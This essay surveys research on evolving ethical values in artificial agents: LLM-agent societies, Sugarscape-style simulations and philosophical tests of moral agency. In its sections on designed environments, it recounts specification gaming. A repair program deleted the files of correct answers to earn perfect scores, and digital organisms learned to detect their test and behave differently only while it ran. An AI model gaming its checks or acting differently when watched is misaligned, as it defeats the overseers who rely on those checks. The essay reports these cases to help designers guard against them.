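Zhou and colleagues use "emergent" for the question of which moral types come to dominate. They accept that each agent follows its instructions, and they don't claim that the agents invented any morals. Children inherit their parent's type without mutation, and no agent can adopt a neighbour's morality.

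The study selects among four moralities that people wrote, and it cannot produce a new one however long it runs. Each type either survives or dies out, so a run can end with only 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of survivors, all of which the researchers could have listed in advance. The design suits the narrower question of how moralities that people already recognise fare against one another under different conditions.

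For that purpose, the prompts must steer the agents. Zhou and colleagues gave records of the agents' behaviour to another language model, which had to guess each agent's type. It guessed correctly about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 78 per cent when the agents had no long-term memory, and to 67 per cent when they also lacked the planning and the second check. These features seem to help agents behave according to their type.

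In a separate test of who would receive life-saving health points, universal agents favoured their own relatives over strangers, although their prompt included an instruction to care about everyone. The same prompt included an instruction to have many children and help them thrive, so the favouritism may be a compromise between the two. It may also reflect how the model portrays a kind parent.

In another test, agents chose hunting partners in 144 combinations of type and strength, with ten trials of each. Universal agents invited everybody. The other three types preferred reciprocal and universal partners, which makes sense even for selfish agents, since they benefit from generous partners. Kin-focused agents invited universal agents less often than reciprocal ones, and some explained that a universal partner might spread its efforts over too many other projects. Some selfish agents picked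 weak partners so that they could take the resources later. None of these arguments appeared in the prompts, though a human could have made any of them.

### Strategies that pass between generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, allowed what the agents inherited to change. Their agents played a version of the donation game in which the donor decides how much to give and the recipient receives twice that amount. Before deciding, a donor could see how the recipient had recently treated others, so agents that had given little could receive less in return.

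Each agent first wrote itself a strategy. At the end of each generation, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest, read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This is cultural evolution, since only the written strategies change while the underlying model stays the same.

The results depended heavily on which model the agents ran on. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became the most cooperative and earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by paying to reduce their wealth, the Claude societies used this option to earn still more, while the other two did not benefit. Societies that ran on the same model also differed from one another, which suggests that the first few strategies can have lasting effects.

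Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is now mostly of historical interest. The experiment still shows that the same game and selection can lead to very different societies. It also shows more than the hunter-gatherer study about how norms can develop, because a newcomer could combine two survivors' strategies or add a new condition. But even an agent whose text described an elaborate ethic could act only by choosing how much money to give or withhold or, in one version, by punishing.

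### Conventions without generations

Norms can also arise without new generations of agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents and asked both to choose a name from the same list. The two agents gained if their choices matched and lost otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and knew nothing about the population as a whole, yet entire populations settled on a single name.

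The agents adjust to their partners within their lifetimes, so this is learning and not evolution. The convention also has no moral content, since an agent that chooses the wrong name loses points but receives no blame.

One finding nevertheless matters for evolving values. Agents that showed no preference between names when tested alone could form populations that kept settling on the same one. To see how this can happen, suppose new agents choose A or B equally often. After a mismatch, an agent that chose B switches to A with probability 0.6, while an agent that chose A switches to B with probability 0.5. Each mismatched pair then adds 0.1 supporters of A on average. Among 24 agents split evenly, about six of the 12 pairs mismatch in a round, so A gains roughly 0.6 supporters. After several rounds A has a clear majority, although new agents tested alone would show no bias.

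Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a name other than the established one, and found that a large enough minority of these agents could overturn the convention. A population's agreement on a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule suits its members better than the alternatives.

### Letting the words mutate

Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior using a large language model*, simulated genetic evolution more closely, with text in place of genes. Each agent inherited a short description of a personality, from which a language model predicted how such a person would play the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, and the model made small changes to the inherited descriptions.

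Cooperative and selfish personalities repeatedly invaded each other's populations, much as simpler strategies do in mathematical models. The personality descriptions could vary far more than the four fixed prompts in the hunter-gatherer study. However, Suzuki and Arita produced mutations by asking the model to make a description slightly more cooperative or slightly more selfish, so people had chosen the possible directions of change even though the wording was free.

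An experimenter could remove that direction by asking only for "a small change", but the mutations would still not be random. A language model that rewrites "Give way to the emptiest battery" will probably produce another sensible instruction, perhaps one about need or taking turns, and is unlikely to write "Give way to robots whose serial number is prime". The model searches mostly among rules that people would find reasonable. This avoids many useless generations but makes unfamiliar values less likely to appear.

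### Recalled or evolved?

Experiments with language models face a contamination problem. When a population of them ends up sharing food, the agents may have discovered during the experiment that sharing benefits them, or the idea may have come from their training data, which includes parables, legal codes, moral philosophy and accounts of Axelrod's tournaments. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may also have learned from that data that tit-for-tat is supposed to do well.

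Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, contrast language model agents with the learners of earlier research, which began with no knowledge of social life. They argue that researchers have to study how a model's prior knowledge and its social situation interact, as psychologists do when they ask how much character and circumstances each contribute to a person's behavior.

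They describe each agent's development with a formula that also shows why contamination is so persistent:

*hᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *fᵢ*(*eᵢ*(*t* + 1), *dᵢ*(*t* + 1))

Here *hᵢ* is the state of agent *i*, *eᵢ* is what it observes in the environment, and *dᵢ* is what it learns from other agents. The function *fᵢ* computes the agent's next state from these. In a language-model agent, the pre-trained model carries out *fᵢ*, so what it learned from human text can influence every update in every generation. If human morality affected only the starting states, many generations of selection might erase its influence, as they can erase the courier robots' random starting values of *g*.

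Contamination enters the experiments in different places. Zhou and colleagues began with equal numbers of each type and allowed no mutation, so the model couldn't fill the population with kind agents. But the model still determined how kind and selfish agents behaved, which affected who survived. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the model also wrote the first strategies and all the later ones. Cooperation could therefore rise because generous strategies won, or because newcomers tended to write generous strategies regardless of what they had read.

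A control without selection would distinguish between these two explanations. The experimenter repeats the run but draws the survivors at random instead of keeping the richest. If sharing rises from 20 to 70 per cent of decisions in the normal run and from 20 to 60 per cent in the control, then the model's rewriting accounts for most of the increase and selection accounts for only about 10 percentage points.

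### Checks for recall

The easiest check is to change the base model. Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline eight times each with Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Kin-focused agents came out ahead in seven of the Qwen-3.5 runs and five of the Kimi-K2.5 runs, compared with six for GPT-5-mini, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But all three models were presumably trained on much of the same text, so they could share a mistake. The researchers also compared the models only in the baseline, whereas the case for universal and reciprocal morality rests mainly on the other settings. A comparison is more informative when the models disagree, as they did in the experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, because selection alone then clearly can't explain the outcome.

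Another check is to disguise the game by keeping the payoffs but changing the story. For example, "rob" might become "operation 4", which moves three units from one counter to another. If agents stop cooperating, much of their cooperation depended on the familiar words. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing*, gave models the same games in different social settings and found that the setting affected their choices. GPT-3.5 was especially sensitive to the setting, while GPT-4's choices depended more on the structure of the game. The study tested single decisions by old models, not evolving populations, but it shows that a story alone can change how cooperative an agent looks.

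Zhou and colleagues tested two rewordings of their prompts, which lowered the accuracy of the guesses about moral type by no more than 3 percentage points. Rewording serves a different purpose from disguise, because it keeps the meaning of the prompt. The agents were still told that they were selfish or universally moral, and could still draw on what they had learned about such characters. Disguises may become less effective as models improve, since a capable model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs.

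Reversing the payoffs would better distinguish a response to selection from imitation of human morality. In the donation game, the experimenter could have each gift take 1 unit from the giver and give the recipient only 0.5, so that two agents that keep helping each other both lose half a unit per round. None of Nowak's five conditions can hold when the benefit is smaller than the cost. A population that responds to selection should therefore stop helping, while one that imitates human morality may keep helping at a loss.

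The hunter-gatherer study is a partial test of this kind. Kin-focused agents were the most frequent survivors in the baseline, but none survived in the two harsher settings, so the model wasn't simply repeating the same moral regardless of conditions. However, Zhou and colleagues never made cooperation a losing policy. In every setting, it took several hunters to kill a large animal, and children needed food from others.

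The most thorough remedy would be to train a model on text without ethics, but such text is hard to identify. Removing philosophy and religion would still leave ethics in novels, court reports, children's stories and complaints about neighbours. Training only on books from before 1900 would exclude game theory but still include the Bible and Aristotle. If the experimenter removed every passage in which somebody thanks, blames or owes somebody else, too little text might remain to teach a model to hold a conversation.

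Experimenters can instead use agents that haven't been trained on human text. Ferrarotti and colleagues review experiments in which agents trained only by reward learned to copy others and learn from experts, without any built-in tendency to imitate. Social learning, at least, doesn't require training on human text. Experimenters could place a population of such agents and a matching population of language models in the same hunter-gatherer world, with the same plants, animals and helpless children. If both populations learned to feed their young and share their kills, the experiment would show that these behaviors can arise without human text. If only the language models did, the experimenters would still have to find out whether the text had supplied the morality itself or only the ability to plan a hunt together.

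## How the designed environment shapes the values that evolve

Replacing language models with agents not trained on text would remove the influence of human writing, but the designer of the simulated world would still influence the result. In the simulated hospital, the designer decides how many chargers there are, how long a robot lasts and whether it can find out how its neighbours have behaved. Each decision makes some habits more advantageous than others. If only one habit is advantageous under these settings, the designer has in effect chosen the robots' ethics, perhaps without noticing.

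### The designer's levers

Eight features of a simulated world most affect which values evolve in it. The table gives an example of each from the hospital, along with the conduct it tends to reward.

| Lever | Example in the hospital | Conduct that tends to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ten chargers for 100 robots | Hoarding and robbery, or sharing as insurance against a bad day |
| Shared danger | Floods that no robot can pump out alone | Warning others and working together |
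| Repeated meetings | Robots stay on one ward for life | Returning favours and bearing grudges |
| Visible reputation | A public log of who gave way | Helping where others can see it, and refusing known free riders |
| Power to punish | A robot can lock another's socket | Obeying whatever rule the punishers enforce |
| Lifespan | A robot lasts five years instead of a week | Patience, and favours that pay off later |
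| Dependence of the young | New robots start with an empty battery | Care for one's own successors |
| Rival groups | Two fleets compete for the same chargers | Loyalty to the fleet and hostility to outsiders |

Some features of the environment can favor either sharing or robbery. If robots run low on different days, sharing works as insurance, because today's donor may need help tomorrow. If they all run low on the same day, nobody has anything to spare and robbery works better. Gower-Winter and Nitschke study this question with simulated Neolithic households in *Do Harsher Environments cause Selfish or Altruistic Behavior?* They vary how often the environment comes under stress and let the households' trading preferences evolve.

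Small changes to a setting of the environment can have large effects. *Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023) rebuilds a well-known artificial society from 1996 in which agents roam a grid, collect sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. The experimenter can switch on seasons, disease, trade, combat and reproduction, and can set the agents' maximum age. By default, each agent greedily moves to whichever cell offers it the most, which may mean killing a poorer agent there and taking some of its stores.

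In *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski varied the number of tribes and the maximum loot a killer could take. With three tribes and a limit of two units of loot, 71 of 200 greedy societies died out within 5,000 time steps. Adding a fourth tribe raised the number of extinctions to 103, increasing the loot limit to three units raised it to 157, and making both changes raised it to 177.

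The program also prevents agents from attacking members of their own tribe, so an observer might mistake this designed restriction for loyalty that had developed within the tribes.

### How one setting can decide whether robots help

Reputation is a clear example, because Nowak's condition for indirect reciprocity lets us predict from a single setting whether cooperation can hold. That setting is *q*, the probability that a robot knows its partner's reputation. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 as before, *q* must be greater than 1/3.

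In a fleet of helpers, a robot that gives and receives help gains 3 − 1 = 2 deliveries. A lone free rider gains 3 whenever its partner fails to recognise it, so it averages 3(1 − *q*). Free riders therefore spread when *q* = 0.25, which gives an average of 2.25, and die out when *q* = 0.5, which gives 1.5.

Suppose a fleet has about 100 robots and each can store the records of 25 others, which makes *q* about 0.25. A programmer with spare memory might double this to 50 records, and the fleet could then sustain cooperation. That choice would largely determine whether the robots help one another, even if the programmer never thought about ethics.

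The starting population matters too. Helpers do better than free riders only when their share of the population is greater than

*c*(1 − *q*) / *q*(*b* − *c*)

At *q* = 0.5 the threshold share of helpers is one half, so a fleet that starts with 40 per cent helpers will lose them. At *q* = 0.9 about 6 per cent is enough. The designer could let *q* evolve by letting robots choose how much to gossip, but would then have to decide how much time and battery power gossip uses.

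### Survival of the "most moral"

Wallach asked how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral" to an evolving system. One difficulty is that if the designer defines goodness and rewards it, the population can at best evolve to follow the designer's definition. For example, robots that earn a point for giving way to a robot with an emptier battery may evolve to do so, but the designer already thought they should. This might be a useful way to build robots, but it doesn't test the designer's belief or add to it.

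If the designer rewards only survival, nothing ensures that the evolved values will be good. Wallach thought that computers might have an ethical advantage over people because they lack motives such as greed. But he warned that evolved agents might not have this advantage, since greed may be essential to evolution. In Spronck and Berendsen's minimal design, the foragers stole almost as often as they foraged, which supports his warning.

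Even the first option may fail, because a population can score well without doing what the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers, many of them about this problem. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move across land by scoring them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved tall, rigid bodies and reached high speeds by falling over instead of walking.

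Two other cases involved GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving it. In the first, the researchers tested whether a repaired sorting program put its output in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In the second, the researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

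A moral score could fail in the same ways. If a designer rewarded fleets for having few quarrels at the charger, the robots might evolve to avoid one another, much as GenProg's program avoided sorting anything. If the score depended on complaints from patients, a robot that blocked complaints would score as well as one that gave patients no reason to complain.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such failures happen. But they think a mismatch between the intended and actual target is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. They also argue that the surprises show good models of evolution don't merely reflect their creators' desires and biases.

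Experimenters don't always get the result they want, but a surprising norm may still depend heavily on the designer. Sims hadn't intended his creatures to fall, yet they fell because his program gave them gravity, a short trial and a score for speed.

### What evolves in Digital Terraria

Researchers can also give agents a complete morality and see how their society fares. Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, did this in their version of Sugarscape, which they call a digital terrarium. Before moving, an agent estimates how each option would change the happiness of everyone it affects. Happiness here means gains in sugar and spice, with a discount for future gains. The agent then chooses the option with the highest utility:

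*U* = *s* × (own happiness) + (1 − *s*) × (sum of others' happiness)

The number *s* is the agent's selfishness. An egoist has *s* = 1, an altruist has *s* = 0, and a utilitarian has *s* = 0.5, which gives everyone equal weight. Suppose a move would give an agent 10 units and make its neighbour lose 6. The move's utility to the agent is 10*s* − 6(1 − *s*), which is positive when *s* is above 0.375. A utilitarian would therefore prefer this move to one that affected nobody, while an altruist would not.

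Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2024), in *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, tested 101 levels of selfishness, each from 100 random starting positions. The society died out in 67 per cent of runs with pure altruists, 62 per cent with pure egoists and none with utilitarians. Altruists gave up their lives for small gains to others, while egoists killed their neighbours for resources. Societies with selfishness between 10 and 80 per cent did well on most measures.

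The moral policies compared in these results did not evolve. Every agent in a run had the same fixed value of *s*, so selection could favour only other traits, such as good eyesight or a low need for food.

In another experiment, Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed egoists with utilitarians. The population grew in more than half of the runs when at least 40 per cent of the initial agents were utilitarians, and in about three-quarters when 60 per cent were. The researchers reported how whole societies fared, but not whether the utilitarians' share of the population increased. Their results therefore don't show whether utilitarianism could spread by selection, because egoists may do very well among considerate neighbours.

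Kremer-Herman and Jiang (2025), in *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, let agents' selfishness change. After each time step, an agent raised its selfishness (*s*) by 0.01 if its stores would now last less time than before, and otherwise lowered it by the same amount. When societies started as pure egoists, this rule reduced extinctions from 89 to 26 out of 200, and average selfishness settled at about 52 per cent.

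The agents changed during their own lives by following a rule the researchers had written, which is a simple form of learning rather than evolution. The starting point also mattered, since societies that began as pure altruists settled at about 25 per cent. Kremer-Herman and Jiang's averages count extinct societies as zero. Excluding the 26 of 200 societies that went extinct raises the overall average from 52 to about 60 per cent. Among the societies that began as pure altruists, excluding the 61 that went extinct raises the average from 25 to about 36 per cent. The researchers left for future work a society in which agents start with different levels of selfishness, where selection could act on the differences.

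Kremer-Herman and colleagues also propose a third resource, "nice", which agents would collect as a reward for ethical behaviour. They want it to represent the parts of a good life that sugar and spice leave out. But if "nice" helped agents leave successors, the experiment would face the first half of Wallach's dilemma, because somebody would have to decide which behaviour to reward.

### Selecting whole worlds

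A designer might leave more to evolution by selecting whole worlds instead of rewarding particular virtues. For example, she could run 1,000 simulated hospitals in which robots that make more deliveries reproduce more, keep the ten hospitals where patients do best, and use the robots from those ten to start the next 1,000. She would still have to define a good outcome, but she wouldn't need to know in advance whether queueing, giving way to the neediest or some unfamiliar arrangement best achieves it.

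In Digital Terraria, Kremer-Herman and colleagues found that agents in the utilitarian societies were poorer on average than those in the egoist and altruist societies. So many agents had died in the other societies that the survivors faced little competition for sugar and spice. A designer who selected worlds by average wealth would therefore have favoured those with the most early deaths.

A designer could test the agents' conduct separately, but they might evolve to pass the test without behaving well elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His program tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves whenever those inputs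 appeared.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some still passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by monitoring copying rates along each line of descent in real time. A designer who wants moral agents would likewise do better to observe their everyday behavior than to rely on occasional tests.

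### Varying the environment

Designers can also vary the environment, since a disposition that succeeds under many conditions is less likely to depend on any one of them. Varying only the starting positions isn't enough. Kremer-Herman and colleagues used 500 random starts, which changed where agents and resources began but left the rules of the world the same. Even three settings for each of the eight levers would produce 3⁸ = 6,561 different worlds.

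The designer also chooses the range of variation, and this choice can matter as much as a single setting but is harder to see. Suppose the earlier robots, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each meet many partners under different values of *q*. A fleet of helpers can resist free riders if those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5, but not if they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.25.

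Agents may also exploit whatever the designer forgets to vary. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous. They changed the poisonous foods every generation so that the networks couldn't inherit the answer, but they always alternated food and poison. The networks evolved to ignore what the food was and reverse their response after each reward or punishment. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

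### Choosing the problems but not the answers

A designer can choose the stimuli without choosing the responses. For example, she could flood the simulated hospital and let the robots move, push objects and flash lights, without providing an action called "help" or "steal". The Lausanne robots were similarly free in how they used their blue light. Leaving responses open makes an unfamiliar norm more likely to appear, though the flood still rewards some responses more than others. If it takes ten robots to move a barrier, the designer has made teamwork valuable even without defining it as an action.

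An experimenter can also influence which values evolve when she fixes problems in the world she designed. When Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, some evolved to fall over, so he let them settle before he began measuring. The change was reasonable because he wanted locomotion, but it ruled out a behavior that had evolved. An experimenter who keeps changing a world until its agents become kind has selected for kindness herself, even if the final program doesn't score it. Experimenters should publish the worlds they discarded as well as the one they kept, so that readers can see this influence.

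### A test across independently designed worlds

None of these methods removes the designer's influence, but comparing worlds built by different designers can help us estimate it. The more widely a norm recurs across independently designed worlds, the less it depends on the designer. Queueing that evolves in 950 of 1,000 runs of one simulated hospital may still depend on how that hospital works. It is much harder to attribute queueing to one team's choices if it evolves in nine of twelve worlds that separate teams built with different bodies, dangers and encodings.

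The three failures would also be informative. For example, if robots in those worlds never met the same partner twice, queueing may depend on repeated meetings. The teams should agree beforehand on what counts as queueing, so that nobody broadens the definition after seeing the results. They should also let agents evolve something other than queueing, since we would learn nothing from the recurrence of a norm that every program forces on its agents.

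Independent evidence is hard to obtain. The Digital Terraria Lab's *Publications* page lists six papers from 2023 to 2025, but they use versions of the same simulated society and so count as roughly one world. Rebuilding another team's world is a weaker test, but it can still expose fragile results. Kremer-Herman and Gupta rebuilt Sugarscape and reproduced much of its original behaviour, but not the finding that trade and lending increased the number of agents the world could support by 10 to 25 per cent.

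Separate teams may also share assumptions. Most will have read the same game theory, and they may build worlds where separate individuals compete for scarce goods. A norm that appears in all their worlds could depend on that shared design. The comparison would be stronger if some teams left out individual ownership, made resources abundant or let agents merge and divide.

Favouring relatives probably comes closest to passing this test so far. It evolved in Waibel and colleagues' robots and in Spronck and Berendsen's foragers, and kin-focused families often survived in the hunter-gatherer society of *Why Are We Moral?*. But the young of both the foragers and the hunter-gatherers were likely to die without care, so their designers gave family loyalty a large advantage. Selfishness towards strangers has appeared in several separately designed worlds, including those of the foragers and the Lausanne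 robots. It might also pass, because the test measures a norm's independence from its designer, not whether the norm is good.

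## When an evolved behaviour counts as an ethical value

Family loyalty might not be an ethical value even if it evolved in every simulated world, because bees are loyal to their families too. They share the food they collect, most workers give up reproduction, and they die defending the hive. Gudmunsen adds that bees sometimes police one another's behaviour. Few people would say that bees have ethics, and it is hard to see why we should say so of courier robots that evolved to do the same things.

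Gudmunsen grants that a bee responds to a moral reason when it helps others to its own detriment, because people describe such behaviour in moral terms and most moral theories recommend it. But bees respond to few kinds of moral reason, and only imprecisely. Gudmunsen illustrates precision with a country of 50 million people, where someone who weighs each inhabitant's interests responds more precisely than someone who considers only the general interest. For Gudmunsen, an agent must match the average human in both precision and the range of moral reasons it responds to before its response counts as adequate.

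That leaves a large gap between bees and people. Five tests, each usually harder to pass than the one before, help to fill it:

1. Helping: agents regularly help others, more often than they would by accident and at some loss to themselves.
2. Enforcement: agents penalise others for breaking a shared rule.
3. Representation: an agent holds the rule in a form that guides both its own conduct and its treatment of others.
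4. New cases: an agent applies the rule to situations that neither it nor its ancestors have met.
5. Revision: an agent can find fault with the rule and change it.

The order isn't strict. For example, a robot working alone could hold to a principle that nobody enforces.

### What would pass each test

Helping is the easiest to establish, since an experimenter can compare the evolved robots with random ones. Enforcement is harder because conformity can be mistaken for it. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses female fruit flies that watched other females mate and then preferred males of the same colour. The preference spread and became a local tradition, but a tradition can spread by copying, without anyone penalising those who depart from it.

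Even hostility towards those who behave differently may not involve a rule. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that much enforcement is a simple reaction in which familiar behaviour makes an observer feel good and act in a friendly way, while unfamiliar behaviour makes it feel bad and act with hostility. A courier robot that reacted like this would shove queue-jumpers in a fleet that usually queued, but it would also shove a robot that reversed into the charger when the others drove in forwards. To test for this, an experimenter could stage an odd but harmless act and see whether the robots punish that too.

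The experimenter should also check whether robots punish a refusal more than a failure. Mathew and Boyd studied this distinction among the Turkana, a herding people in Kenya who raid other groups for cattle, in work described in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024). They told participants about imaginary warriors who had contributed too little to a fight. Participants were more willing to criticise a coward, or refuse to lend him an animal, than to treat an unskilled warrior this way. In the simulated hospital, the experimenter could jam one robot's wheels so that it can't give way, and compare how the other robots treat it with how they treat one that refuses to.

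One way to test whether a robot represents a rule is to find the part of its network or memory that seems to hold the rule, alter it, and watch what changes. If a single representation guides the robot, it should start pushing in and also stop penalising others for pushing in, whereas if it has two separate reflexes, only one of these behaviours is likely to change. This is a better test than requiring the robot to state its rule in words because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, people can't precisely state many of their own norms, such as how far to stand from someone they are talking to.

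*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* tests whether people who have observed how others punish certain violations apply the same enforcement rule to violations they haven't seen before. An experimenter could use a similar design with robots that had evolved to queue at a charger, by having them use a lift for the first time. Queueing at the lift would be evidence of a general rule, unless the lift and the charger produced similar sensor readings.

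Revision requires the robot itself to criticise the rule, so it isn't enough for selection to replace robots that follow one rule with robots that follow another. Suppose a robot gives way to whichever robot has the emptiest battery, but also has a rule to protect patients. It notices that robots carrying blood have larger batteries and keep losing their turn, so it starts letting them through, even though this reduces its own deliveries. Davenport (2014), in *Moral Mechanisms*, argues that societies need such "misfits" and gives the suffragettes and Martin Luther King as examples. A population in which every robot merely enforced the existing norm would have no misfits.

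### A useless taboo that taught enforcement

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) shows how far enforcement can develop without any understanding of why a rule matters. The experiment placed agents in a world with 24 colours of berry. Each population had 12 agents, and eight at a time played games of 1,000 steps. The agents began with random neural networks, saw only the pixels around them, and learned by trial and error.

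A berry was worth four points. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, every further berry gave it only one point. The delay made it hard for an agent to learn which berry had harmed it.

Agents could also fire a beam, which took 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that fired it. The program marked any agent that ate a taboo berry with a colour that only the other agents could see. Hitting a marked agent removed the mark and earned 35 points, for a net gain of 15. One condition had no taboos, one made the poisonous berry taboo, and one made both that berry and a harmless one taboo. Köster and colleagues call the extra taboo a "silly rule".

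Eating a harmless berry gained an agent four points, while being hit as punishment took away 35, so eating one lost points on average once the chance of a hit exceeded 4/35, or about 11 per cent.

Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of taboos, but never without taboos. After the initial learning, groups with taboos also earned more than groups without them, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of taboos and divided training into ten periods. The groups with the silly rule clearly earned the most in the fourth and fifth periods. Their smaller advantage in the sixth was not statistically significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

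Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, then to hit marked ones, and then to avoid taboo berries. The silly rule helped because it created more offenders, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, whereas agents must learn to avoid each colour separately. Better punishment then made it easier for other agents to learn which berries to avoid.

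Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training also tended to spend less time poisoned in the next fifth. This correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weak with two (−0.39), where it could easily be due to chance. Köster and colleagues therefore also tested agents individually, placing each in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and were quicker to hit a marked agent.

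These agents could enforce a rule without knowing its purpose, because they responded to a mark that looked the same whether the berry was poisonous or harmless. With the same rewards, they could presumably have learned to punish agents for eating a healthy berry or helping a neighbour.

The result also doesn't explain how norms begin. The experimenters chose the taboos and supplied the reward for punishing, and they say they haven't shown that punishment would evolve. The agents learned during their lives, without inheritance.

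In the empty room, agents avoided the harmless taboo berry even though nobody was there to punish them. This doesn't show whether they valued the taboo for itself, because they weren't learning there and would have kept their old habits. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes sincere endorsement of a norm, where compliance is an end in itself, from compliance for another purpose, such as avoiding punishment. It proposes measuring the difference by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. If the agents went on learning without anyone to punish them, they would probably start eating the berry, since it was worth four points and nothing else in their rewards favoured the taboo.

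### Norms as what a community approves of

Leibo and colleagues explain norms without relying on a fixed reward for punishment. They define a sanction as anything said or done that conveys social approval or disapproval. A convention is a pattern that people repeat mainly because others have done so before. Behaviour is normative when a convention of approving it, or of disapproving of the alternative, extends across a whole community, including strangers. One of the researchers grew up in a family that made everyone wash their hands on coming home, which was a convention within the family but not a norm by this definition.

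They also describe how to test whether an agent responds to sanctions. In simplified form, let *p*(*a* | *m*) be the probability that an agent with memory *m* performs action *a*. The experimenter adds a record of somebody disapproving of *a*, which produces a new memory *m*′. The agent is sensitive to sanctions if

*p*(*a* | *m*′) < *p*(*a* | *m*)

For example, a courier robot might push in 40 per cent of the time, but only 25 per cent after the experimenter adds a complaint to its memory. The complaint can be about a different robot, because people learn norms from gossip as well as from criticism of their own conduct.

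Leibo and colleagues think that norms could evolve among machines alone under three conditions. The machines must be able to learn and apply norms. They must occasionally make errors in reproducing the norms they receive from humans, so that new versions appear. The norms must also affect which machines or practices succeed. The researchers consider this likely because appropriate behaviour makes communication more efficient. Machines might penalise one another by restricting access to data, computing power or the network.

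These conditions supply the inheritance, variation and selection that any evolutionary process needs. But because the machines start with human norms, even a much-altered result would descend from human ethics. The account also covers both good and bad norms, since Leibo and colleagues accept that shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour. We can use it to establish that a fleet has a norm of queueing, or of robbing strangers, but not whether either norm is ethical.

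### Gudmunsen's case for evolution

Gudmunsen places stricter demands on the individual agent. To count as a moral agent, it must respond adequately to moral reasons, be autonomous and have intentional states. The last condition is fairly easy to meet because Gudmunsen defines intentional states by their function, as philosophers often do when they attribute intentions to groups. By this definition, many artificial agents already have them.

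Gudmunsen illustrates the conflict between the other two conditions with a "Moral Decision Machine", which applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations. It can respond to moral reasons as people do, but it isn't autonomous, because it always defers to human judgments. Programming the machine with its own principles may not make it autonomous, because the programmer then chooses them.

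Gudmunsen argues that an agent can be autonomous only if the causal source of its actions is not another agent. Even if a designer wants a machine to decide for itself, every ability she gives it or leaves out will affect what it does. Assembling the machine at random might remove her influence, but probably wouldn't produce a coherent agent. Gudmunsen prefers evolution because it can produce coherent agents without being an agent itself.

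The argument works better for natural evolution than for a simulation. Gudmunsen acknowledges that experimenters would have to be sufficiently "hands off", and this may be very hard. If changing one memory setting determines whether the courier robots help one another, the programmer looks like a causal source of their behaviour.

Davenport suggests a different way for a machine to be responsible for its conduct. Manufacturers are responsible for a robot's hardware and learning mechanism, but not for rules it picks up through chance encounters. A designed robot could then become responsible through learning, without evolving. Gudmunsen could reply that the designer still determined how the robot would learn from those encounters, but much the same is true of an experimenter who designs an evolving world.

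Evolution might also fail to produce moral agents. Gudmunsen divides moral capacities into biological, psychological and conceptual ones. Bees have biological dispositions to help. Chimpanzees also have psychological capacities, such as sharing aims and reacting emotionally to others' intentions. Probably only humans have conceptual capacities, which let them reason with abstract moral ideas. Gudmunsen expects simulated organisms to evolve biological capacities readily and psychological ones with more difficulty, but sees no reliable way to evolve conceptual ones. An experimenter might add conceptual capacities by design, but this could undermine the agents' autonomy.

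### Does ethics require feeling?

Some philosophers think that an agent must be conscious to respond to moral reasons. One argument for this view is that an agent that has never felt pain can't understand why causing pain is wrong. A courier robot might be very effective at reducing a number that represents a patient's pain without the pain mattering to it. Moor likewise included consciousness among the features of a full ethical agent.

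Gudmunsen replies that people competently recognise moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. Two obvious objections are that we have good reason to believe other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are impossible to check. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the argument to non-humans and claims that there may be no definite answer about whether they are conscious.

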